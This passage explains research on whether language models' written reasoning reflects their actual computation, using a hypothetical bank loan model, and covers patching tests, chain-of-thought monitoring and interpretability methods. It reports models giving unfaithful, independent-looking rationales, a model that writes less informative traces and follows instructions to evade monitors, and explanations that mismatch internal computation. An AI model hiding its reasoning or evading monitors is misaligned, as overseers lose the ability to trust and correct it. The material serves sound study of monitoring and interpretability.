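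For the text edit, they replace "Dorrin" with "Suvik" in the model's own reasoning, delete everything after it and let the model continue. The patch takes longer:

1. Run the model on the changed problem, where it writes "Suvik", and save the activations at that word in one layer.
2. Run it on the original problem until it has written "Dorrin".
3. Overwrite the activations at "Dorrin", in the same layer, with the saved ones.
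4. Let the model continue, and see whether it answers "Brenno".

The text still reads "Dorrin" throughout. When researchers use a proposed procedure to predict a patch's outcome, they call the patch an *interchange intervention*. The prediction is important because a careless change to the activations can disrupt the model without revealing anything about the step. If the model gives a third answer, the patch has disrupted it and doesn't count as a success.

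| Intervention on Qwen3-4B | Answers that changed to the predicted one |
|---|---|
| Edit the step in the text | 88.2% |
| Patch the underlying fact in the prompt and let the model write its reasoning afresh | 83% |
| Patch the stated step in layer 8 of 36 | 76.9% |
| Patch the same activations in at a random position | 11.3% |
| Patch after the model has answered | 0% |

In another control, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane patched in a name from an unrelated problem. The model gave that name as its answer in only 1% to 15% of cases, so patching doesn't simply make a model repeat whatever name the researchers insert.

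The results are good evidence that Qwen3-4B usually used the steps it wrote, but they also show that the outcome depends on the test. In a case-by-case comparison, 111 answers changed only under the text edit and 14 only under the patch. The gap between the tests was widest on the easiest problems, at 20.2 percentage points for two hops and 6.6 for six.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates dependence. An edited transcript contradicts the facts in the prompt, and the model may adopt the new name even if it would otherwise have found the answer another way. But the patch may understate dependence, because it leaves the layers below it unchanged and later words can still pick up the original name from them. Even the patch to the prompt changed only 83% of answers, which suggests that the method can't do much better. Relative to that 83%, patching the stated steps achieved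 about 93% of the possible effect (the preprint gives 96%, which doesn't follow from its figures). It seems safest to treat the 88.2% from text editing as an upper estimate and the 76.9% from patching as approximate.

The smaller model depended less on its written steps. For Qwen3-1.7B, the patch succeeded in 68.4% of cases at two hops but 29.7% at six, while the text edit scored 9 to 19 points higher throughout. Qwen3-4B stayed between 75% and 79% at every length. Bigger models do not necessarily depend more on their text. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* notes that, in the family Lanham and colleagues tested, a model with 13 billion weights scored higher on their measure than other models with between 810 million and 175 billion.

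These experiments used artificial lookups and two small models from one family, a setting very different from a loan model. The researchers kept only runs with a correct answer in the right format, 224 of 250 for Qwen3-4B and 120 of 250 for Qwen3-1.7B, so the rates don't cover the reasoning behind wrong answers. Roughly a quarter of Qwen3-4B's steps failed the patching test, so the results support a claim about most steps but not all.

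Finding the same concepts inside a model with and without its written reasoning doesn't establish that those concepts affect its answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, compared the activations of five models with 1.7 to 9 billion weights when they answered directly and after a chain of thought. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks activations down into features, each meant to correspond to one concept. They then removed the features common to both runs and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. High overlap raised the chance of a large effect by only 8% over the baseline. Some shared concepts that did affect the answer never appeared in the written reasoning.

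### Where the answer settles

Truncation can show where in the text an answer becomes fixed. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) applied it to three open models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B-A4B-it). They used four problem sets covering competition mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science.

They cut each trace after every sentence, closed the reasoning there and made the model answer immediately. Let pᵢ be the probability the model gives its preferred answer after i sentences. The *commitment boundary* is the sentence with the largest jump, pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁. For gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the answer tends to settle in a single sentence rather than gradually.

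The position of the boundary depended mainly on the model. For gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, it often came after only 13% to 23% of the reasoning, and for gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. The models kept writing well beyond it, often with phrases that suggested doubt or rechecking, but the answer hardly changed. Scalena and colleagues call this later text *epiphenomenal*, meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it.

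The text before the boundary does seem to matter. Models sometimes favoured one answer with some confidence and later switched to another, and traces with such switches were more than twice as long as those without. Scalena and colleagues also corrupted gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, by changing a random share of the numbers by up to 5. With 20% of the numbers corrupted, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs if the corruption came before the boundary and in 95% if it came after. With 50% corrupted, the figures were 27% and 72%.

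This comparison is slightly uneven because when the researchers corrupted the earlier text, they removed everything after the boundary, so the model had no later steps in which to detect the corruption. When they corrupted the later text, the model still had the intact earlier reasoning available. A fairer experiment would corrupt the earlier text and let the model continue from there.

That experiment would also show whether the later checks are real. A clerk who adds up a column twice and gets the same total has really checked it, because she would have corrected her answer if the second total had differed. Truncation can't distinguish her from a clerk who only pretends to add the column again, since the answer stays the same in both cases. It also tends to count successful corrections as part of the earlier reasoning, because when a check changes the answer, the model settles on its final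 answer only after that check. The text after the boundary therefore consists mostly of checks that found nothing wrong.

Scalena and colleagues warn against calling the later text useless, since it may adjust the model's confidence or help with follow-up questions. They also left out problems that the model could answer correctly without reasoning, so their results describe problems where writing out the reasoning helped.

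For the loan model, where the boundary should fall depends on the applicant. If her ratio is 0.45, the decision should settle once the model has compared it with 0.40, and a later remark about missed payments should not change it. If her ratio is 0.30 and she has missed four payments, the decision should settle only when the model reaches the number of missed payments. If the bank found that the refusal was fixed before either figure appeared, it would have good reason to doubt the trace.

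### When the model can't do without the text

Written steps are more trustworthy if the model needs them to reach the answer. A forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains that a single pass is therefore not expected to handle computations whose depth must grow with the length of the input. If the model writes down a partial result, the next pass can start from it. In an idealised model, t written steps are enough to simulate any computation that takes t steps. When a task exceeds what one pass can do, the model has to do some of the work in the text.

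METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tests this argument. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B mathematics problems that they had failed to solve in ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer. A correct answer meant that the model had almost certainly used the clue. The 131 clues ranged from simple to complex, and METR measured how often each model could solve each clue without writing anything. The three hints it borrowed from Anthropic's earlier work were trivial for every model, so models that omitted them from their reasoning had not needed to write about them.

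For clues that a model couldn't use without written reasoning, METR found only three plausibly unfaithful traces in 21,272. It counted a trace as faithful if it either showed every major step or acknowledged the clue. That standard is looser than the one used in the hint studies. When METR required an explicit mention of the clue, models weren't reliably faithful even on complex clues. METR also used an unusual prompt to make models rely on the clues, which could have made the models more willing to mention them. The looser standard still suits a bank's question better, because a bank cares more about whether the trace shows the steps than about whether the model acknowledges the clue.

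The loan rule takes only one division, two comparisons and a count, so a large model may manage all of it in a single pass. The bank can test this by telling the model to answer with one word. If the model still decides borderline files correctly, it can do the calculation without writing it out, and a written calculation is no longer strong evidence that the decision came from it. If the model fails on those files but succeeds when it writes out its reasoning, it needs something in the text, and the bank can then ask whether it needs the ratio.

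### Traces as a warning system

An incomplete trace can still be useful for *monitoring*, in which a person or another model reads the reasoning to catch misbehaviour. The monitor needs only some sign that something is wrong, not a reconstruction of the path. METR used OpenAI's o3 model to classify whether a model had used a clue, based on its reasoning and answer. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the traces that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. It did almost as well on trivial clues, which the models often used without acknowledging them.

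These figures are impressive, but even a monitor this accurate can give mostly false warnings when misbehaviour is rare. If 1 loan decision in 1,000 used a forbidden factor, only about 1 in 39 of its warnings would be genuine. A bank that can review every flagged file may accept that. An unflagged file would probably be free of the factors the monitor looks for, but that wouldn't show that the model had followed the loan rule.

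*Monitorability* is how well a monitor can infer properties of a model's behaviour from what it sees. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely released model, was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. In the tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a second model, the monitor, read Astra's reasoning and answered questions about what Astra had done. Some of these questions were close to the bank's own, such as which steps Astra had taken on problems with only a few valid solution routes.

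Averaged over all the tests, Astra's written reasoning was less informative than Sol's at most trace lengths. OpenAI attributes this mainly to Astra's shorter traces, some empty or nearly empty, and to its "reduced propensity and necessity for verbalizing its reasoning". The gap mostly closed for longer traces, but there were exceptions. In one set of health questions, an outside opinion shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning gave an "independent-looking rationale". Astra acknowledged the opinion in its final answers more often than Sol did, so a monitor that read only the answers did better with Astra.

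Astra can also do much more without written reasoning than earlier models could. OpenAI cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute which suggest that the length of task it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. As this ability grows, the necessity argument holds for fewer tasks.

Astra is also better at controlling what it writes. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed instructions about the form or content of its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol. When the testers told it to think about something other than the question, it described a sunlit desk and a coffee mug, then correctly named the official they had asked about. That answer can't have depended on the written text, but answering only required recalling a fact. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text. The necessity argument holds for tasks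 that still require written steps.

OpenAI adds that most of its worrying findings come from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitors, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. It still wants auditing methods that don't rely on the chain of thought. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that the company's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing". A bank that switched from Sol to Astra could therefore get equally accurate decisions with less informative traces, and would have to repeat any dependence tests with the new model.

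### A loan trace without mistakes

Suppose the bank collects 3,000 traces and finds that every one matches the loan rule, from the numbers in the file to the decision. If the script that checked them is correct, this proves the trace claim for those runs. It also proves the output claim for them, because each decision is the one the written steps require, but it does not settle the dependence claim.

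To test it, the bank could cut a trace just before the ratio and force a decision. If the model still decides borderline files correctly, it didn't need to write the ratio. The bank could also change the written 0.45 to 0.35 for an applicant with no missed payments, then let the model continue. A switch to "approve" would show that the decision can follow the written ratio, although, as with Qwen3-4B, the edit may overstate how much the model relied on it in the original run. If the model still refuses, the bank should read what it wrote next. The model may not have used the number, or it may have recalculated 1,800 ÷ 4,000 and corrected the mistake, which would be evidence of a real check. Someone with access to the weights could also run the patching test, which leaves the visible text unchanged.

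Even if the decision always depends on the written 0.45, the text doesn't show how the network got that number from 1,800 and 4,000. The model's own explanation of its arithmetic is just more text, so finding out requires tests on the activations, unless code outside the model does the division.

These experiments can also help the bank answer the applicant who asked why it refused her. She had a ratio of 0.45 and four missed payments, and the trace gives the ratio as the reason. If the bank changes the written ratio to 0.35, the model should still refuse her, because four missed payments are enough, so the bank can't tell from the decision alone whether the model followed the path. It can tell more from the next written step, where a model that follows the path should count the missed payments and give them as the reason. If the model refuses her straight after "0.35", without correcting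 the number or mentioning the payments, the bank has no good grounds for telling her that the ratio was the reason.

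## How is a claim about internal computation tested?

To test a claim about a network's internal computation, a researcher specifies in advance which activations hold each quantity in the claimed reasoning path. She then overwrites those activations and checks whether the output changes as it should if the network follows that path. A bank needs a test like this to learn how its model got 0.45 from 1,800 and 4,000, or whether a model that answers in one word computes a ratio.

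The prediction has to come first because it is easy to tell a convincing story about a network after looking inside it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, cite several studies in which plausible explanations of a network turned out to be misleading, either because they were incomplete or because they described something that wasn't there. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept an explanation as valid only if it refers to real parts of the network, traces a causal chain step by step and makes predictions that could fail.

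### Matching a network to a path

*Causal abstraction* makes this requirement exact. It is a mapping from a network to a simpler procedure under which corresponding interventions on the two have matching effects. For the loan rule, the mapping assigns one set of activations in the network to the ratio, another to the count of missed payments and another to the decision. It also translates the activations in each set into a value, so that one pattern counts as a ratio of 0.20 and another as 0.60.

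In slightly simplified notation, Geiger and colleagues require that

τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i))

for every intervention i in a stated set. Here L is the network and H is the path. The intervention i might overwrite the activations at the ratio's place, and ω(i) is the matching change to the path, such as setting the ratio to 0.60. Run gives all the values that result, and τ translates activations into the path's variables. On the left, the researcher changes the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, she translates the change first and then runs the path. If the network implements the path, both routes give the same values.

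To build τ, she can run the network on many files and label each file's activations at the place assigned to the ratio with the ratio the path computes for that file. If two files with different ratios produce identical activations there, the labels conflict and the mapping fails before she intervenes on anything.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give an example small enough to check completely. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The path compares the shapes in each pair and then checks whether the two results agree. They set a small network's weights by hand so that four neurons handle the first comparison and four others handle the second. With three shapes, there are 81 possible inputs and 531,441 ways to run the network on one input while overwriting each comparison's neurons with their values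 from another run. They checked these interventions in code, and the network matched the path in every case.

Nobody can list every input to a large language model, and a trained network rarely matches a tidy procedure perfectly. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that research on such models in practice aims at *approximate* causal abstraction, which tolerates some mismatches. Researchers therefore need to score how closely the network matches the procedure.

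### Two hundred pairs of loan files

The usual score is *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the path predicts:

IIA = (1/N) Σ 1[τ(Out(L, i)) = Out(H, ω(i))]

N is the number of interventions, Out is the final output, and 1[…] equals 1 when the two sides match and 0 when they don't.

Suppose a researcher claims that one set of activations in the loan model holds the ratio and another holds the count of missed payments. She picks two applicants who have never missed a payment. The first has debt payments of 800 and an income of 4,000, a ratio of 0.20, and the model approves him. The second has debt payments of 6,000 and an income of 10,000, a ratio of 0.60, and the model refuses him. She then reruns the model on the first applicant, but replaces the activations said to hold the ratio with those from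 the second applicant's run. If her claim is right, the model now uses a ratio of 0.60 and should refuse the first applicant. Next she restores the original run and replaces only the activations said to hold the count of missed payments. That count is zero for both applicants, so the model should still approve the first.

The tester needs several kinds of pair, because debt or income alone, or a finished decision stored at the same place, could also flip the decision.

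| File the model runs on | File that supplies the ratio's place | Path's prediction | Rival that predicts "approve" instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 ÷ 4,000, none missed | 6,000 ÷ 10,000, none missed | Refuse | The place holds only income (800 ÷ 10,000 = 0.08) |
| 2,400 ÷ 12,000, none missed | 1,200 ÷ 2,000, none missed | Refuse | The place holds only debt (1,200 ÷ 12,000 = 0.10) |
| 6,000 ÷ 10,000, four missed | 800 ÷ 4,000, none missed | Refuse, because of the missed payments | The place holds the finished decision |

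The place might instead hold a verdict that the ratio is too high. She can check this by raising the limit to 0.70 in the prompt of the file that receives the values. A stored ratio of 0.60 should then leave the approval unchanged, whereas a stored "too high" would still cause a refusal.

Suppose she builds 200 pairs like the first two in the table, with ratios of 0.20 and 0.60 and no missed payments, and tries both interventions on each. She counts a pair as a success only if both results match the path, and 184 pairs succeed. The score is 92%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 87% to 95% if the pairs are a random sample.

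This is good evidence that, on files like these, the decision usually depends on something at that place that behaves like the ratio. It doesn't mean that the model follows the path on 92% of files, because the 92% is a share of interventions. It also doesn't cover ratios of 0.39 and 0.41, where a rough estimate of the ratio might fail. The evidence about missed payments is much weaker. Overwriting that place changed nothing, as predicted, but the same would happen at a place the model never uses. To test it properly, the researcher has to write in the value from an applicant with four missed payments and see an approval turn into a refusal.

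The other 16 pairs could have failed for several reasons:

- If the model still approves, it may keep a second copy of the ratio elsewhere, or it may decide some cases by another route. Should 14 of the 16 come from one district, the postcode would be the obvious suspect.
- If the model produces neither "approve" nor "refuse", the patch has probably created a combination of activations that never occurs in an ordinary run. That says little about the path.
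- If overwriting the missed-payments place changed the decision, that place also carries other information, perhaps some of the ratio.
- If the model was already wrong on one of the unpatched files, the pair was a poor test, and the researcher should have checked for this beforehand.

If she tries to eliminate the failures by enlarging the place to cover a whole layer at every token, overwriting it replays the other file from that layer onwards. The score would rise to nearly 100%, but she would learn nothing about the ratio.

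An average can also hide important failures. Geiger and colleagues note that some uses may require a perfect match on certain inputs for safety, and describe a stricter measure that uses the worst mismatch instead of the average. A bank that must give every refused applicant a true reason would want the score for the group where the match is worst, as well as the overall 92%.

### Finding the place

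In the worked example, the researcher already knew where to look. If she didn't, she might start by training a probe to predict each file's ratio from the activations. If the probe succeeds in the middle layers and fails in the early ones, the middle layers are worth testing.

But, as Manek warned, a probe can read information that the model does not use. Geiger and colleagues adopt three conditions for saying that part of a system represents something. The part must carry the relevant information, the system must use that information for the task, and the part must be able to misrepresent it. An interchange intervention tests whether the system uses the information. It also creates an error by making the model treat a ratio of 0.20 as 0.60.

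Testing is also difficult because trained networks tend to spread a quantity over many neurons, each of which also helps to encode other things. *Causal Abstraction* illustrates this with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that a network stores in two neurons after rotating them by 20 degrees. The input (1, 0) produces activations of about 0.94 and −0.34, and the input (0, 1) produces about 0.34 and 0.94. Overwriting either neuron therefore changes the stored values of both inputs. Rotating the axes back by 20 degrees gives each input its own axis, so a researcher can change one without changing the other.

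In a language model nobody knows the right rotation in advance. *Distributed alignment search* learns it:

1. Choose a layer, start with an arbitrary rotation of its activations, and assign a few of the new axes to the ratio.
2. Carry out an interchange intervention along those axes only, rotate back and let the model finish.
3. Compare the output with the path's prediction, and adjust the rotation so that the predicted output becomes more likely. The model's own weights stay fixed.
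4. Repeat over many pairs, then measure the score on pairs that played no part in the search.

Geiger and colleagues trained a network on the shapes task instead of setting its weights by hand. They could not find groups of neurons that matched the two comparisons, but the network matched the path after they applied a rotation.

The search adjusts the rotation to raise the same score that later serves as evidence, so it may find axes that work only on the kind of file it used. Testing on new pairs helps, and testing on a different kind of file helps more. Geiger and colleagues mention a task in which a model judges whether a price lies between two numbers, and a researcher can switch the currency from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira. For the loan model, a researcher could search with files that list monthly incomes and test with files that list weekly ones. Limiting the search to rotations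 also matters, because a mapping of unlimited complexity can match a network to almost any procedure.

*Circuit discovery* starts from the behaviour instead of a named quantity. A researcher overwrites one component of the network at a time with its value from another file, and keeps the components whose replacement affects the decision. She then overwrites all the other components at once. If the model still makes the same decisions, the components she kept form a *circuit*, a part of the network proposed as sufficient for the behaviour. This shows which components the behaviour depends on but not what each one computes, so she still needs a hypothesis about the ratio and a test of it.

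### Causal scrubbing

Chan and colleagues at the research organisation Redwood Research introduced *causal scrubbing* in 2022. It tests all the changes to a model's activations that should not affect the output if the claim is true, whereas an interchange intervention usually tests a change that should. Geiger and colleagues class the basic operation of causal scrubbing as a kind of interchange intervention because the new activations also come from real runs on other inputs.

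The researcher first writes down a hypothesis about what each part of the network contributes. She then replaces every part's activations with those from other files that are equivalent under her hypothesis. For an applicant with debt payments of 1,800 and an income of 4,000, she might take the activations for the ratio from a file with payments of 900 and an income of 2,000, because both ratios are 0.45. The activations for missed payments can come from any file with the same number of missed payments. Parts that are irrelevant under her hypothesis, including whatever carries the postcode, can take activations from any file. She works backwards from the output, choosing files for the inputs to each part in the same way.

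If the hypothesis is right, the model's decisions should agree with the rule as often as before. If agreement falls from 99% to 80%, for example, something the researcher treated as interchangeable affects the decisions, and she can restore the parts one at a time to find out which ones matter.

Scrubbing's advantage for the bank is that it tests whether the path is complete. A model could compute the ratio, pass 92% of interchange tests, and still refuse some borderline applicants because of their postcode. Ordinary interchange interventions don't change the postcode's activations, so they may miss this. Scrubbing replaces those activations with values from other districts, which should change some of the model's decisions.

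However, a vague hypothesis can pass easily. If the researcher claims only that the decision depends in some way on the whole file, the test allows few replacements, so the model keeps working. A high score is impressive only when the hypothesis allowed many replacements. The score is also usually an average over many files, so a replacement that improves some decisions and worsens others may barely change it.

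### Attribution graphs

All of these tests need a proposed path. In 2025 Anthropic published a method for constructing a candidate path from a single run of a large model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues described it in *Circuit Tracing*, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The method produces an *attribution graph*, a diagram of how internal features influenced one another and the output on one prompt.

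The layers of a language model contain attention, which moves information between tokens, and blocks of neurons, which process the information at each token. Single neurons are hard to interpret because they respond to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a *transcoder* to imitate the blocks of neurons using a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as Texas or a number that ends in 5. The *replacement model* is the original model with the transcoder in place of its blocks of neurons.

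The replacement model imitates the original imperfectly, so on its own it would often give a different answer. To correct this for a particular prompt, the researchers copy the attention patterns from the real run and add an *error term* at each layer and token, equal to the difference between the real neurons' output and the transcoder's. This makes the replacement model reproduce the original's output exactly on that prompt. The researchers can then calculate how much each feature contributed to each later one, discard the weak links and group related features by hand.

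The graph can leave part of the computation unexplained even when the output matches exactly. Suppose that one layer of the loan model pushes towards "refuse" with a strength of 10, and the features account for 7. The error term supplies the other 3 without explaining their source, so they could include a postcode effect. Because the attention patterns are copied, the graph also doesn't explain why the model attended to one part of the file and not another. And since the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers have to check its main links by changing features in the original model.

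In one example, researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features related to naming a capital to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step. But the graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the path through Texas wasn't the only influence on the answer, and "Dallas, then Texas, then Austin" is an incomplete account of the run.

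The addition case is more directly relevant to the bank's question. Given 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku used two parallel routes. One estimated that the sum was in the low-to-mid nineties, and the other worked out from the 6 and the 9 that it ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

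The output claim is therefore true of the schoolbook method, and the model's explanation matches that method step by step, but the implementation claim is false. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums from human-written text and separately learned its own way of doing them, so the mismatch need not mean it was hiding anything. A loan model that describes long division when asked how it got 0.45 could be wrong for the same reason.

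These examples come from the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure is their own judgement of how often they learned something useful, so it can't be compared with an interchange score. For the remaining prompts, the method failed to reveal an orderly path, but the model may still have followed one. Even a short prompt could take a person hours to interpret, so the method can't be used on every loan decision.

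### Changing words the model hasn't written

By 2026 researchers could run simpler interventions on larger models and over whole sets of prompts. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, repeated key experiments on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and used Opus 4.6 for some analyses.

Their tool is the *Jacobian lens*. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. For every layer, the researchers measured how small changes in the activations affect the model's final layer, at the same token and at later ones, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. This gives each token in the model's vocabulary a direction in that layer. Activations that point strongly in the "spider" direction tend to make the model write "spider", either immediately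 or later. The researchers can list the words whose directions are strongest in the activations, or swap the strengths of two words and leave the rest of the activations unchanged.

For example, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in the lens, a readout of the model's internal state, but not in the prompt or the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" in that internal state, the answer changed from 8 to 6. According to the paper, the swap was necessary because the word in the readout might have tracked the computation without affecting it.

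Gurnee and colleagues then tried such swaps on 50 prompts with a known intermediate step. The answer implied by the new concept became the model's first choice in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These are among the closest published figures to an interchange score for large commercial models, although they moved activations along word directions instead of copying them from another run.

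The "ant" direction might already partly encode the answer, "6", in which case the swap would have supplied the answer along with the animal. To check, the researchers compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer itself at different depths. The concept swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has.

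They also tested how much of a probe's signal affects the model's answer. For 90 prompts, they built a probe for the unspoken concept from average activations and split it into a part that the lens's word directions could express and a remainder. The word-related part accounted for about 10 to 15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer as intended in 28% of trials, and this fell to 6% when the researchers held the relevant word directions at their original values. A probe can therefore read a concept very well from activations that have little effect on the answer.

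Whether a model uses a concept can also depend on the task. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages and swapped the name of each passage's language for another in the lens. In one case they replaced "Spanish" with "French". The model then said the language was French when asked to name it, and chose Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed a French sentence inserted into the text. The lens had shown "Spanish" about equally often in all these tasks.

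A model can also use information that doesn't appear in the lens. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right point, although the lens showed no line length. When researchers asked for the length, the number appeared, and changing it changed the answer. So a blank readout wouldn't show that the loan model had failed to compute a ratio, because the model could be using the ratio in a form that the lens can't read.

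This work comes closest to the loan rule in arithmetic. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and it correctly answered 49 in one step. In the lens, 21 first ranked top about 71% of the way through the network, 42 followed roughly eight percentage points later, and 49 ranked top only in the final layers. In patching experiments, the same depths mattered causally. Here a large commercial model formed named intermediate quantities in the order a procedure requires, without writing them down.

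The evidence is weaker for swapping numbers than for swapping other concepts. In a wider test, the researchers applied the same swap to four different questions for each category. Replacing France with China, for example, should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. The swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The researchers suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the representations that the lens captures, or that its working form of a number may not align with the direction for the written word.

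A ratio is harder still, because the lens has one direction per token and "0.45" usually takes several tokens. Written reasoning makes this easier. When the researchers suppressed the strongest word directions throughout a band of layers, Sonnet 4.5 lost much less accuracy on school mathematics problems if it wrote out its steps than if it answered directly. Presumably the text carried the intermediate results instead.

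Anthropic has released code for the lens, and *J-Space*, an explainer from Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, sets out to reproduce a small example on one of them. A bank with an open model could therefore try the lens itself. Distributed alignment search would probably be better for finding the ratio, because it can learn a direction for a quantity that has no single word. The bank could use the lens to suggest which layers to search.

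## Can different procedures pass the same internal test?

Different procedures can pass the same internal test. A swap of activations counts against a procedure only if the network's output differs from the output the procedure predicts, so two procedures that predict the same output for every swap in a test will get the same score, however many swaps there are.

Suppose the place assigned to the ratio in the loan model holds only the verdict "over the limit", not the value 0.45. The rival procedure, which multiplies, also produces that verdict, but without calculating a ratio. If every prompt sets the limit at 0.40, both hypotheses predict the same decision for every swap.

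Changing the limit can show whether the model stores the ratio or the verdict at that place, as in the earlier check with a limit of 0.70. A researcher takes the activations there from a file with a ratio of 0.45 under a limit of 0.40 and patches them into a prompt with a limit of 0.50. A stored ratio should then lead to approval, and a stored verdict to refusal. She needs to patch two files without missed payments, one that the model would otherwise approve and one that it would otherwise refuse, because patching a place the model never uses would leave both decisions unchanged.

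| Receiving applicant's ratio (limit 0.50) | Decision without the patch | If the place holds the ratio | If it holds the verdict | If the model never uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Approve | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
| 0.60 | Refuse | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |

Even a clean result does not rule out some rival explanations. The model would refuse both applicants if the place held either the verdict or the amount by which the ratio exceeds the limit (0.05). It would approve both if the place held the ratio as a percentage, or the ratio's logarithm.

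Researchers call this problem *non-identifiability*: more than one explanation meets the criteria, so the criteria can't identify the right one.

### Counting explanations in tiny networks

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how severe the problem can be. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler operations in many ways. One procedure checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1. Another checks whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse.

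The network was small enough to search exhaustively, and the researchers did so in two ways. Starting from the network's parts, they ran every possible circuit by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in these circuits as a logical operation consistent with its activations. The circuits averaged 535.8 such readings each, about 45,500 in total.

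They also started from the procedures, listing 56 ways of computing XOR and testing two of them. They found 159 mappings from these two onto the network with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. Both procedures had such mappings, so the standard score was not enough to identify which one the network used.

Larger networks had more possible explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

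These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement, because two circuits count separately even if they differ only by a connection that has no effect. XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell as they added functions, up to four. The loan rule has billions of possible files, so it allows far more demanding tests.

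But a large model also has far more places to look for circuits. In a bigger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits are also not unique in Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes up to 1.4 billion weights. Those circuits had different structures but carried out the same function, so the disagreement between them was partly superficial. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), by contrast, found that its circuits were not functionally interchangeable. A researcher who finds two circuits therefore has to test whether they do the same thing.

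Separately trained networks can also behave the same way but use different mechanisms. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, trained 30 small networks to perfect accuracy on one task. The smallest group of units that carried the key variable had two units in 10 networks, three units in 19 and four units in one. The bank should therefore repeat its internal tests whenever its supplier retrains the loan model, even if accuracy hasn't changed.

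### When the mapping does the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a more general result. If the mapping between a network and a procedure can be as complicated as the researcher likes, any network can be matched perfectly to any procedure for its task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list never ends.
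- No layer loses any information about the input.
- At every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The procedure's steps fit into the network's layers in the right order.
- The network gives correct answers on the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Language models meet the first because their inputs are finite strings of text, which can be listed. Sutter and colleagues prove that language models almost surely satisfy the second before training, if their activations have unlimited precision. They concede that the third may fail in theory.

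A loan model that has memorised the right decision for every file shows why the theorem holds. Its activations still identify the file, so a complicated enough mapping can recover the debt and income from them, divide one by the other and label the result "ratio". After a swap, the mapping can compute the decision the path predicts and output activations that produce it. The network passes the test even though the mapping did all the arithmetic.

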